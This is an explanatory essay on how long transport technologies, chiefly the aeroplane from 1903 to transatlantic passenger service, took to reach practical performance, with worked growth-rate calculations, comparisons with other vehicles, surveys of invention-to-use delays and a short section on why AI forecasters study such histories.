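# How long technologies take to reach threshold performance: the historical record of transport

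## Milestones, thresholds and rates of improvement: the basic terms

Most machines work badly at first. There is usually a gap, which may last months or decades, between the day a device first does its job at all and the day people other than its inventors can use it regularly. Transport is a good field for studying how long this gap lasts and whether machines improve gradually or in jumps, because people have been timing and measuring vehicles for a long time.

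For the aeroplane, the gap between first demonstration and threshold performance begins in December 1903, when powered flights covered hundreds of feet at most. Its end is harder to date. It could be 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, or the later year when an ordinary passenger could buy a ticket for the crossing. People who agree on the facts of early aviation can still give answers decades apart, because the length of the gap depends on what they count as the first demonstration, which performance measure they track, and where they set the threshold.

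A first demonstration is the first time a device performs, however badly, whatever function the analyst has chosen to track. Practical capability is performance good enough for regular use by outsiders. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a survey of several dozen technological trends by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages for about a month in 1858 and then failed. A second cable did not work until 1866, so practical capability came eight years after the first demonstration.

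A performance measure is the quantity one tracks, such as speed, range, altitude or fuel per seat-kilometre. Any machine has many. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight for the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, including output per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, output per day in the hands of users, and injuries to workers. A new gin could do very well on one of these and change nothing on another. Similarly, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph was an enormous advance for short messages but possibly not for long ones. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry a letter across. But by Grace's estimate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

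A threshold is the level of performance at which a new use becomes possible or worthwhile. Geography sets some thresholds. An aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic nonstop, and until it had that range, its speed didn't matter for the crossing. A binding requirement is a minimum like this one, which a vehicle must meet before its other qualities count. Competition sets other thresholds, because a new vehicle has to beat the ship or train that people already use, which may also be improving. Thresholds of safety and comfort are vaguer still, and much of the disagreement about when vehicles reached them is about what passengers should have to tolerate.

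### Linear and exponential improvement

Suppose a vehicle has a top speed of Q0 at the first demonstration. If improvement is linear, the speed grows by the same amount, a, every year:

Q(t) = Q0 + a·t

If improvement is exponential, the speed grows by the same proportion every year:

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

Here t is the number of years since the start and k is the improvement rate. When Q grows exponentially, a plot of its logarithm against time is a straight line with slope k, which is why forecasters often fit straight lines to logarithms.

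For small values, k is nearly the same as the yearly percentage gain (k = 0.05 means 5.1 per cent a year). For large values, the percentage gain is noticeably higher than k. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a version of Moore's law in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. That is a gain of about 40 per cent a year and a k of about 0.35.

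The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or roughly 0.69/k. Under exponential growth it stays the same at every level of performance, so going from 500 to 1,000 kilometres an hour takes as long as going from 50 to 100. This assumption may be too strong for some vehicles, but it has empirical support. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite studies going back to 1965 in which the performance of many technologies grows exponentially over the long term, each at its own fairly constant rate. Single products often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. Singh and colleagues regard these curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential that do not hold up over longer periods. Their evidence is good but incomplete, because reliable measurements exist for only a little over thirty technologies, which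 account for less than 15 per cent of US patents.

AI Impacts follows a looser convention. Its researchers treat every trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when unsure.

### The time to a threshold

Call the threshold Q* and the time needed to reach it T. At that moment Q0·exp(kT) equals Q*. Dividing both sides by Q0 and taking logarithms gives

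T = ln(Q*/Q0)/k

Only the ratio of the threshold to the starting value matters. Multiplying the number of doublings needed by the doubling time gives the same answer.

Suppose a hypothetical flying machine reaches 50 kilometres an hour at its first demonstration and becomes useful at 400, so its speed must double three times. This takes 27 years if speed doubles every nine years (growth of about 8 per cent a year), or 18 years if it doubles every six (about 12 per cent a year). A difference of four percentage points in yearly growth, which would be hard to detect in a few years of patchy data, therefore changes the date by nine years.

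The choice between a linear and an exponential model can matter even more. Say the machine goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour in its first nine years. It reaches 400 after 27 years if its speed keeps doubling every nine years, but after 63 if it adds 50 every nine years instead. Early measurements would do little to show which model was right, because halfway through the first nine years the machine would be doing 71 kilometres an hour under the exponential model and 75 under the linear one.

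When growth is exponential, a mistake about the threshold usually changes the wait less than a mistake about the rate. If the machine turns out to be useful only at 800 kilometres an hour, twice the original figure, the wait grows by a single doubling, from 27 years to 36. The same happens if the first machine was really half as fast as its inventors reported. But an error in k stretches or shrinks the whole interval, and k varies enormously across technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites measured rates from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year. Taking those figures as values of k, three doublings would need about 67 years at the slow end and a little over three at the fast end. So a general belief that "technology improves exponentially" is almost no help in predicting when a particular machine will become useful.

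Even with the right k, T is only a central estimate. Farmer and Lafond, who studied the costs of 53 technologies, model each year's change in the logarithm as a steady drift plus a random shock. After a bad year, progress resumes from the worse position rather than returning to the old trend, so the shocks accumulate and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose the yearly shocks to the invented machine have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, or about 10 per cent. After 27 years, the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks is 0.1 × √27, or 0.52, which is equivalent to nearly seven years of progress at a nine-year doubling time. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows k exactly.

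### Jumps and changes of pace

The formula assumes that k is constant and that performance never jumps ahead of the trend line. Either assumption can fail, and the two failures are easy to confuse.

A discontinuity is a new record far above the past trend. AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation is done with logarithms. AI Impacts points out that if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives in one step, there is no discontinuity by this measure.

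A change in growth rate is a lasting shift to faster or slower improvement. It can happen with or without a discontinuity. The two invented series below both start by gaining ten units a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity only | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 240 | 250 | 260 | 270 | 280 | 290 |
| Change in growth rate only | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 220 | 250 | 280 | 310 |

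The series with the discontinuity gains 110 units in year 4. That is eleven years of progress in one year, or a ten-year jump, and growth then returns to its old pace. The series with the change in growth rate gains 30 units in year 4, which puts it only two years ahead of the trend, and few people would notice. But its faster pace continues, and by year 9 it is ahead of the other series.

An observer in year 4 cannot know which kind of series they are in. The rule at AI Impacts is to keep the old trend after one surprising record and generally to start a new one after two in a row. Real data are rarely as tidy as the table. Grace found vast and sudden changes in the rate of progress in the land speed record, but the new records came so close together that none was very far from the average. If the researchers had been quicker to treat a short run of records as a trend, they would have counted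 several moderate discontinuities in the same data.

A one-time discontinuity of ten years means the hypothetical flying machine reaches the threshold ten years sooner. If its doubling time instead drops from nine years to six after the first doubling, the remaining two doublings take 12 years instead of 18, and the time saved grows with each later threshold.

### The best machine and the typical one

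Much of the long-run evidence on vehicles consists of record series, which are dated lists of the best value achieved so far on one measure. A record series can stay flat or rise but never fall, even if the machine that set the record is lost and nobody builds another.

The best machine may be far from typical. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to Grace, its owners apparently never filled its holds, it ran at a loss for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. During that time, the record for ship size reflected a single commercial failure and was a poor guide to the ships merchants commonly used.

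There are still good reasons to use records. Singh and colleagues use a definition of long-run improvement that includes only the record-breaking points for a technology as a whole. It excludes the histories of single firms and product generations, which tend to flatten even while the technology keeps improving. Records are also the figures that people wrote down. They work well for estimating k, but much less well for deciding when a machine became useful.

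If ordinary machines trail the record by a constant ratio, the time-to-threshold formula also gives the delay before they reach the same performance. If ordinary aircraft are always half as fast as the record holder, they reach any given speed one doubling time later, which is nine years in the slower version of the invented example. A constant ratio is doubtful, though, where builders sacrifice payload, comfort or safety to set records. The record can then improve faster than the machines in regular service, and its growth rate overstates the improvement users get.

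In its record series, AI Impacts enters the best value its researchers are confident of. If they know only that progress happened some time between 2010 and 2015, they enter it in 2015. Old series therefore date progress slightly late and show slightly low values, and missing records can make gradual progress look like a jump.

### Why AI forecasters study transport

People who forecast artificial intelligence want a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a base rate, because AI's own record is short. AI Impacts (2015) set out to count past discontinuities to provide a baseline for expectations about AI. Vehicles suit the purpose because their records are long, dated and in physical units. Forecasts of AI milestones also combine a measure, a rate and a threshold, as the sum above does. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*,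 tracked the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes. A threshold of one working month, 167 hours, was thus six and a half doublings away, or a little under four years, and their published range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031. *METR time horizons now 10x year* later put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which would halve the wait. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 delays any given task length by two doublings, which was 14 months at the older rate. AI has no unit as solid as the kilometre per hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute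 tasks to thirty-minute ones is much easier for AI systems than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

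## The aeroplane from 1903 to regular Atlantic service

By 1903 people had been gliding for fifty years, and a small unmanned steam-driven aeroplane had flown more than half a mile. *Some Aviation Growth Events* (Spearman, 2002) credits the English inventor George Cayley with a glider that in 1853 carried his unwilling coachman on what was probably the first manned flight in a heavier-than-air craft. Cayley never had an engine light enough for powered flight. In the 1890s Otto Lilienthal built and flew many hang-gliders in Germany and recorded what he learned, until a gust stalled one of them in 1896 and he died in the crash. Percy Pilcher, who followed Lilienthal's methods in Scotland, was working towards a powered machine when he crashed as well.

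Samuel Langley, the astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, skipped gliding and worked with powered models. On 6 May 1896 his 25-pound Aerodrome No. 5 flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds and landed gently, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. That November another of his models flew three quarters of a mile before its fuel ran out. Both flew further than any of the Wright brothers' 1903 flights. Counting unmanned machines would therefore move the first demonstration to 1896 and add more than seven years to every delay measured from the Wrights' first flights.

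Langley's full-sized, piloted Aerodrome never flew. On 7 October 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched it with his assistant Charles Manly at the controls, and it fell straight into the Potomac. A second attempt on 8 December also failed. WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012) reports that the government and the public then lost confidence in Langley's designs. Spearman attributes both crashes to the catapult. The National Air and Space Museum, in *Langley Aerodrome A*, blames Langley's decision to enlarge his models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a machine big enough for a pilot. Enlarging a model is difficult partly because doubling every dimension of an aeroplane multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load.

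### Engines and control

Langley's engine was excellent. McCutcheon (2022), in *Selected Early Engines*, gives it 52.4 horsepower and a weight of 207 pounds, or about 4 pounds per horsepower. Google Arts & Culture gives 2.4 pounds per horsepower, apparently for the engine without its cooling system, and ranks it as the best in the world until 1906. The Wrights' engine was crude by comparison. The National Park Service, in *The Wright Flyer*, lists it at 12 horsepower and 170 pounds, or 14 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights therefore flew with an engine three and a half times as heavy for its power as the one in Langley's aeroplane, which fell in the river.

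An aeroplane could not take off if its engine weighed too much per horsepower, but reducing the weight below that limit did nothing to keep the machine steady. Wilbur Wright told engineers in 1901 that several builders had already made engines that were light enough. Hobbs, who had spent his career designing aircraft engines, thinks the brothers were right to see control as the basic problem, as he writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. A pilot has to keep correcting the aeroplane as it pitches up or down, rolls to one side and swings left or right. The Wrights practised on gliders first and left the engine until they had settled the airframe. They aimed for 8 horsepower, started work on the engine shortly before Christmas 1902, and had one running about two months later.

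Engines in working aeroplanes then got lighter quickly. The later Wright figures below are the midpoints of the ranges Hobbs gives. The figures for the Liberty, an American First World War engine, and its successor come from *Aircraft Engine Design*, Wilson's 1924 lecture to naval officers.

| Engine | Period | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's Aerodrome | 1903 | 52 | 4.0 (2.4 bare) |
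| Wright, first flight | 1903 | 12 | 14 |
| Wright, experimental | 1904–05 | 15–21 | about 9 |
| Wright, upright four-cylinder | 1908–11 | 28–42 | about 5 |
| Liberty | 1917–18 | 400 | 3.0 (2.2 bare) |
| Curtiss D-12 | early 1920s | 400 | 1.75 bare |

The best bare engine of 1903 was nearly as light for its power as the Liberty was fifteen years later. The record power-to-weight ratio therefore hardly improved while aeroplanes went from flying 852 feet to crossing the Atlantic. Among engines that actually flew, the ratio improved roughly fivefold over the same period.

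### From 852 feet to 24 miles

On 17 December 1903, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The brothers took turns flying into a 27-mile-an-hour wind, and on the fourth and last flight of the day Wilbur covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. The National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight* describes the Flyer as hard to control, pitching up and down as Orville overcorrected. After the last flight a gust rolled the Flyer over, and it never flew again.

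The brothers' best flights of 1904 lasted about five minutes and covered about 2¾ miles. Their next machine, the Flyer III, at first performed worse. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, in *1905*, counts eight flights in the early summer of 1905, none longer than 20 seconds and all ending in damage. On 14 July Orville hit the ground at more than 30 miles an hour and went out through the top wing. The Wrights enlarged the elevator, the movable surface that controls pitch, by more than half and moved it well forward of the wings. They also gave the pilot separate control of the rudder, which on the earlier machines had moved with the wings. By 26 September Wilbur could stay up for 18 minutes. On 5 October he flew 30 circuits of a field near Dayton, Ohio, covering more than 24 miles in 39.5 minutes, and landed when he ran out of fuel.

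This looks like fairly steady growth in a series of records, but someone watching the new machine that July had good reason to think the Wrights were getting worse results than before.

The Flyer III did not yet have practical capability, because only its inventors flew it, and they then stopped flying. The Commission nevertheless calls it "the world's first practical airplane". Alex Heckman, vice president of museum operations at the Dayton park that displays it, likewise says in ASME's *The Birth of Practical Aviation* that the brothers needed most of two years after Kitty Hawk to make something marketable.

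### The pause, and a second start in France

Within days of the long flight the Wrights offered the machine to the US Secretary of War, who turned them down. They feared that rivals would copy the design before they had a secure patent and a buyer, so in November 1905 they took the Flyer apart and hid the pieces. They did not fly again for nearly three years, and they would not show the aeroplane to a customer who had not first agreed a price. British officials refused to buy something they had not seen. French officials doubted that anyone could fly 24 miles without every American newspaper reporting it, and they thought $200,000 was too much.

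Pilots in France, meanwhile, were starting almost from nothing, and their progress can be compared with the Wrights'. Alberto Santos-Dumont made the first powered flight there in 1906. The next year Henri Farman bought a biplane from the Voisin company and began setting records. Afterburner's *10 November 1907* reports that he flew 771 metres that October, his longest flight of the season so far, and 1,030 metres on 10 November, when he became the first European to stay up for more than a minute. In October 1908 he flew 27 kilometres across country from Châlons to Reims in 20 minutes, according to Science Museum Group's *Henri Farman 1874*.

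By then Wilbur Wright had taken a machine to France. On 31 December 1908 he flew 124.7 kilometres (77 miles) over Le Mans and won the first Michelin Cup, a yearly prize for distance. Farman won the next one on 3 November 1909 by flying 234.212 kilometres (145 miles), according to *3 novembre 1909 Henri Farman* (2025), from the French defence research institute IRSEM. That was 227 times the 1,030 metres he had flown just under 24 months earlier, an increase of 7.8 doublings. His distance had doubled every three months, the same rate the Wrights achieved between 1903 and 1905.

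The match is close partly by luck, and Farman had more than a year to study the Wright machine once it was in France. Still, it suggests that progress was much faster per month of actual flying than per calendar month. The Wrights' record rose from 24 miles in October 1905 to 77 at the end of 1908, which is 1.7 doublings in 39 months, or about 23 months per doubling. Excluding the nearly three years when they didn't fly, the figure is three to five months.

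Louis Blériot made the most famous flight of 1909 on 25 July, when he crossed the English Channel in 36½ minutes. The flight set no distance record and was shorter than the one Wilbur Wright had made circling a field in Ohio in 1905, but he had passed a geographical threshold, and people cared about that far more. The following month, 23 aircraft competed at an international meeting in Reims, where Farman made the first flight of more than 100 miles, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909*.

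### How fast distance grew

The doubling time is the time between two flights divided by the number of doublings in distance. The increase from 852 feet to 24 miles is a factor of 149, or 7.2 doublings. These doublings took 21.6 months, so distance doubled every three months.

The table repeats the calculation for four later flights. The time for Farman's 1909 flight comes from the list of aviation records in Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. Karl Ingold made the 1914 flight in Germany. In the last flight, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop crossing of the Atlantic, from Newfoundland to Ireland, in a Vickers Vimy, a bomber designed during the First World War.

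| Flight | Distance (km) | Time in the air | Average ground speed (km/h) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | 0.26 | 59 s | 16 | – |
| October 1905 | 38.6 | 39.5 min | 59 | 3 months |
| November 1909 | 234 | 4 h 18 min | 54 | 19 months |
| February 1914 | 1,699 | 16 h 20 min | 104 | 18 months |
| June 1919 | 3,040 | 15 h 57 min | 191 | 6.4 years |

For the whole decade from 1909 to 1919 the doubling time comes to 31 months, a little over two and a half years.

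Some of these inputs are more reliable than others. If the series starts from the first flight of 17 December 1903, at 120 feet, instead of the fourth, the first doubling time drops to just over two months. If it uses distance through the air instead of over the ground, the doubling time rises to four months. Wilbur flew 852 feet over the ground, but about 3,200 feet through the air because he was flying against a steady 27-mile-an-hour wind. The 1919 figure of 3,040 kilometres (1,890 statute miles, or 1,640 nautical miles) is the distance between the places where Alcock and Brown took off and landed. The Vimy's range was at least that, and perhaps more.

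Most of the early gain in distance came from longer time in the air. Farman flew slightly slower in 1909 than Wilbur had in 1905, but for six and a half times as long. Paul Tissandier's official speed record of May 1909, set in a Wright biplane, was 34 miles an hour, which is also the Park Service's figure for the 1903 Flyer's speed through the air. By these figures, speed had not increased in five and a half years, while distance over the ground had risen nearly five hundredfold. After 1909 the gains came from both speed and time in the air. The Vimy flew three and a half times as fast as Farman's biplane and stayed up 3.7 times as long. It stayed up no longer than Ingold had in 1914, though, so all the growth in distance between those two flights came from speed.

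Growth slowed when fuel replaced control as the limit on distance. The first flights were short because the pilots could not control their machines. Once the Wrights had solved that problem, they could fly until the tank was empty. Going further then meant lifting more fuel or burning it more slowly, and both required better engines and airframes. A forecaster who extended the three-month doubling time from October 1905 would have expected a flight of 3,040 kilometres by May 1907, and one who extended the 19-month doubling time from November 1909 would have expected it in 1915. Growth slowed further after the 1919 crossing. In 1938 two British bombers flew 11,526 kilometres from Egypt to Australia, which implies a doubling time of about ten years since the crossing.

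### Airlines, the DC-3 and the ocean

The first airline, which Count Zeppelin founded in Germany in October 1909, flew airships. The RAF Museum credits it with carrying 34,000 passengers between 1910 and 1913, when an aeroplane could typically carry one or two. A company in Florida began the first scheduled aeroplane service in January 1914, taking one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, but closed within months. Lasting services began in 1919, including a daily one between London and Paris.

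In the United States the early airlines relied largely on mail for their income. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) describes how an act of 1925 opened mail routes to private contractors on generous terms. A second act, in 1930, paid contractors for the space they provided, whether or not mail filled it, and paid extra for multiple engines, radio and navigational aids. A contractor could therefore earn more by buying a larger and better-equipped aeroplane. Passenger traffic grew nearly fourfold between 1930 and 1935.

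The Douglas DC-3, an all-metal airliner with 21 seats, entered service in 1936. Historians often call it the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone. Its operating costs per seat-mile were nearly 50 per cent below those of the Ford Trimotor, introduced a decade earlier. Mowery reports that the DC-3 made up more than 86 per cent of deliveries to the main US domestic airlines between 1936 and 1941.

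Mowery counts the DC-3 as a breakthrough, but the same figures also fit a gradual account. Halving a cost in ten years means cutting it by just under 7 per cent a year. Small improvements cut the running costs of the DC-3's competitor, the Boeing 247, by 6.1 per cent a year between 1933 and 1940. From 1933 to 1970, airliner costs per seat-mile fell tenfold, or 6 per cent a year. Comparing two aeroplanes ten years apart does not show how evenly costs fell in between, and airlines that replaced a Trimotor with a DC-3 did see a sudden drop. But the Douglas engineers' skill lay in combining technologies that nearly all existed already. German engineers had pioneered the monocoque body, in which the skin carries much of the load, in the 1920s. Government researchers had developed the wing sections and the cowlings around the engines, and chemists had improved the fuel.

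Regular passenger flights across the Atlantic took slightly longer. A pilot attempting a record can fill the aeroplane with fuel, but an airline has to leave room for paying passengers. Pan American Airways developed its ocean routes with a succession of large flying boats, and in June 1939 the Boeing 314 began carrying passengers between New York and Europe on a regular schedule, with a stop in the Azores. This was twenty years after Alcock and Brown's flight, which had also sharply raised the record speed for crossing the ocean. German airships had already carried paying passengers across the Atlantic for several years.

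| Threshold | First reached | Years from December 1903 | What the aeroplane needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained controlled flight | October 1905 | 1.8 | Control in all three motions |
| Military purchase | August 1909 | 5.6 | Performance to a written specification |
| Scheduled passenger service | January 1914 (briefly); 1919 (lasting) | 10; about 15½ | Reliability |
| Profitable airliner | 1936 | about 32½ | Low cost per seat-mile |
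| Atlantic passenger service | June 1939 | 35.5 | Long range with a paying load |

The military date is when the US government first bought an aeroplane, a Wright Model A that cost $30,000, including a $5,000 bonus for exceeding the specification. Spearman dates the sale to 1908, the year the Wrights first demonstrated the machine to the army.

Much of the spread in the table arises because different customers had different requirements. Armies could accept danger and expense that airline passengers would not, and they could use an aeroplane that carried only a pilot and an observer. According to Spearman, when war broke out in August 1914, France had 1,400 military aeroplanes, Germany 1,000, Russia 800, Britain 400 and the United States 23. Outsiders were therefore using the aeroplane regularly within eleven years if soldiers count, or after about sixteen if the test is a lasting public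 service.

### What set the pace

Money prizes strongly influenced how far people flew between 1907 and 1910. The Aéro-Club de France gave Farman awards for passing 150, 300 and 500 metres. In January 1908 he won 50,000 francs, then about $10,000, for a one-kilometre circuit. By comparison, the Wrights' bicycle business, which paid for all their experiments, brought in at most about $3,000 a year, according to Hobbs. The *Daily Mail* gave Blériot £1,000 for crossing the Channel and Alcock and Brown £10,000 for crossing the Atlantic. Prizes also affected what people measured. The Michelin Cup went to whoever flew furthest without touching the ground, so pilots had no reason to carry a useful load, and early distance records probably overstate how quickly aeroplanes were becoming useful.

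The effect of the First World War is harder to judge. Mowery puts US output at 49 aircraft in 1914 and 14,000 in 1918, and military demand paid for engines as powerful as the Liberty. Yet flight distance grew more slowly from 1914 to 1919 than in any earlier period in the table. If it had kept doubling every 18 months, as it had since 1909, an aeroplane could have flown 3,040 kilometres in 1915. That trend might not have lasted, and wartime pilots were not competing for distance records, but the war may well have delayed the Atlantic crossing, although it also produced the aeroplane that made the crossing. Development also slowed after the war. US military production fell to 263 aircraft in 1922, and Wilson said that engine development had stagnated for a time because so many wartime engines were left over.

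Government laboratories came too late to help the pioneers. The US Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915, and the committee's first wind tunnel began running in June 1920, a year after the Atlantic crossing. The committee's influence is much clearer in the airliners of the 1930s, when Douglas used its cowlings, wing sections and tests of retractable landing gear. Mowery gives the committee's total funding from 1915 to 1940 as $81 million in 1972 dollars, less than a third of what its successor, NASA, spent on aeronautics in a single year in the late 1970s.

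Safety rules also influenced aircraft development, sometimes unintentionally. In 1931 a Fokker airliner crashed and killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and the US government banned the type from carrying passengers. Airlines urgently needed a replacement, which led to the Boeing 247 and then to the DC-2 and DC-3.

### How much one history can tell

Each of these causes operated once, and several overlapped. American aviation fell far behind French aviation between 1908 and 1914, while the Wrights were suing competitors over a patent broad enough to cover all known ways of keeping an aeroplane laterally stable. US courts upheld the patent, but German and French courts were more sceptical. The lawsuits could explain the gap, but the US Army was also buying very few aeroplanes, and the country had no war nearby. Mowery finds little evidence that patents strongly influenced the pace of innovation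 in aircraft overall. The aeroplane's history alone cannot settle how much the lawsuits mattered, because it offers no comparison with a United States that did not have them.

People also study the aeroplane because it succeeded. In 1913 an observer could reasonably have picked the airship as the practical flying machine, since it had an airline and had carried 34,000 passengers. Airships crossed the Atlantic on a schedule before aeroplanes did, but then disappeared from passenger travel. A reference class that includes only successful machines cannot be used to estimate how often promising ones fail.

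The aeroplane's history alone does not show whether five and a half years to a military sale, or 35 years to an ocean service, is fast or slow for a new vehicle. The three-month doubling time might be peculiar to flight, where a small gain in control can turn a hop of a few seconds into half an hour in the air. It might equally occur whenever inventors start from a machine that barely works.

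## Other vehicles, and surveys of the delay from invention to use

The histories of other vehicles help show whether the aeroplane was quick or slow to reach threshold performance. The table below gives three dates for each of five vehicles: its first demonstration, its first regular service, and the first time it clearly beat its rival at something people wanted. The first two dates for the locomotive and the car, and the date the steamship entered service, match those in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016).

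| Vehicle | First demonstration | First regular service | First clear superiority | Years to service | Years to superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamship | 1783: 15 minutes up the river Saône | 1807: 150 miles up the Hudson in 32 hours | 1838: westward across the Atlantic in 15 days | 24 | 55 |
| Steam locomotive | 1804: ten tons of iron at about 2½ mph | 1825: coal trains at up to 15 mph | 1829: about 30 mph | 21 | 25 |
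| Motor car | 1885: about 10 mph | 1888: a journey of about 65 miles | 1908: about 40 mph | 3 | 23 |
| Helicopter | 1907: a hop of a foot or two | 1944: one passenger at a time | 1944: rescue from jungle | 37 | 37 |
| Liquid-fuel rocket | 1926: 41 feet up | 1944: a range of about 200 miles | 1942: a test flight of nearly 120 miles | 18 | 16 |

Steamships were slow to take over ocean routes largely because they had to carry all their coal with them. Riverboats could stop for fuel, and Robert Fulton's was carrying passengers between New York and Albany in 1807. In 1838 the *Great Western* carried enough coal to cross the Atlantic and reached New York in 15 days, when a sailing packet usually took about five weeks. But speed was its only advantage. Sail remained cheaper for bulky cargo, and by Bento and Wilson's count, builders had produced only a tenth of the eventual total of steamships by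 1880.

Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 pulled its load but broke the cast-iron rails, so the track needed improving as well as the engine. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 with locomotives hauling coal, but most of its passengers travelled behind horses until 1833. George and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* reached about 30 miles an hour in trials in 1829, roughly three times the speed of a good stagecoach.

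The car went on sale very early, while it was still less dependable than a horse. Karl Benz had a model for sale by 1888, and a few enthusiasts were willing to buy one. The Ford Model T, which ordinary farmers could afford and repair, followed twenty years later.

Helicopters took a long time to develop, partly because they were hard to control. French machines lifted a man off the ground in 1907, but nobody had a helicopter fully under control until the German Focke-Wulf Fw 61 flew in 1936. In April 1944 a US Army Sikorsky R-4 brought four men out of the Burmese jungle, one at a time. The helicopter was slower than an aeroplane and carried less, so it was used only for jobs that an aeroplane couldn't do. It therefore came into regular use at the same time as it became the better vehicle for those jobs.

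In a test in October 1942, a German V-2 rocket flew further than any gun had ever fired, nearly two years before the army began using it against cities. It was much less impressive than a bomber, since it carried only about a ton of explosive, often missed by miles and could be used only once.

The aeroplane's first scheduled service came after ten years and its first lasting ones after about fifteen and a half, sooner than in four of these five cases. Little more than that can be concluded from five famous vehicles, and every date involves a choice. Bento and Wilson date the first steamboat to 1776, when the inventor of the 1783 boat made an earlier attempt. Using their date would add seven years to both of the steamship's delays. Judging the steamship by bulk freight instead of fast passage would add decades.

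### Driverless cars and air taxis

In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant travelled less than eight miles. In October 2005 a car from Stanford University finished a 132-mile course in just under seven hours. Fifteen years later, the company Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

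The driverless car therefore has a regular service, but whether it has outperformed human drivers depends on the performance measure. In late 2026 driverless taxis still run only in particular cities, while a human driver can go almost anywhere. The delay also depends on the starting date. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van that drove itself along an empty motorway at about 60 miles an hour, and counting from then makes the delay 33 years instead of 15.

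Electric air taxis, small battery-powered aircraft that take off vertically, are at an earlier stage. The first manned flight of an electric multicopter, in Germany in October 2011, lasted 90 seconds. In July 2021 a prototype from the American company Joby flew more than 150 miles on one charge with nobody on board, and in October 2023 Chinese regulators certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang. Fifteen years after the 2011 flight, air taxis are not yet in ordinary use for city travel.

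### Four surveys

Researchers have been measuring such delays over larger samples since at least the 1930s. Godin (2013), in *Innovation Without the Word*, describes an early attempt by the American sociologists William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan. The economist John Enos made another while studying how oil refiners adopted new processes, and published it as *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962). Two later surveys came out of climate policy, where it matters how soon a new energy technology can make a difference. One was Bento and Wilson's. The other was by Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*

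| Survey | Sample | Start | End | Average (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Gilfillan, 1933 | Inventions of many kinds | Origin of the invention | Ready for commerce | Median 33 | 2 to several hundred |
| Enos, 1962 | 35 products and processes | Conceived in roughly its commercial form | First commercial use or sale | Mean 13.6, median 8 | 1–79 |
| Bento and Wilson, 2016 | 16 energy technologies, including seven vehicles | First production in series | 2.5% of the potential market | Mean 22, median 20 | 4–85 |
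| Gross and colleagues, 2018 | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 | 20–69 |

The averages differ by a factor of four, mostly because the surveys timed different things.

Ogburn and Gilfillan thought that most inventions were slight improvements on existing devices, each a step in a process rather than the creation of something new. If so, an invention has no natural starting date, which makes their own measurement of delays awkward. Gilfillan's more detailed averages put 176 years between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, then 24 years to the first practical use, 14 more to commercial success and 12 more to important use. The delay to important use is therefore 50 years if counted from the first working machine or patent, or 226 if counted from the first idea.

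### Enos and the two phases

Enos reasoned that an innovation requires many steps, such as finding capital, building a plant and hiring workers. If the steps follow one another and each takes a random, independent amount of time, the total delay should follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. His 35 cases did not fit, because a normal distribution with their mean of 13.6 years and standard deviation of 16.3 years would put about a fifth of innovations before their own inventions.

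The distribution of the 35 delays is lopsided. Twenty lasted eight years or less, and six lasted more than twenty years. The refrigerant Freon took one year and the fluorescent lamp took 79. The mean is therefore a poor guide to the typical delay, and even the median gives little indication of the risk of a very long one.

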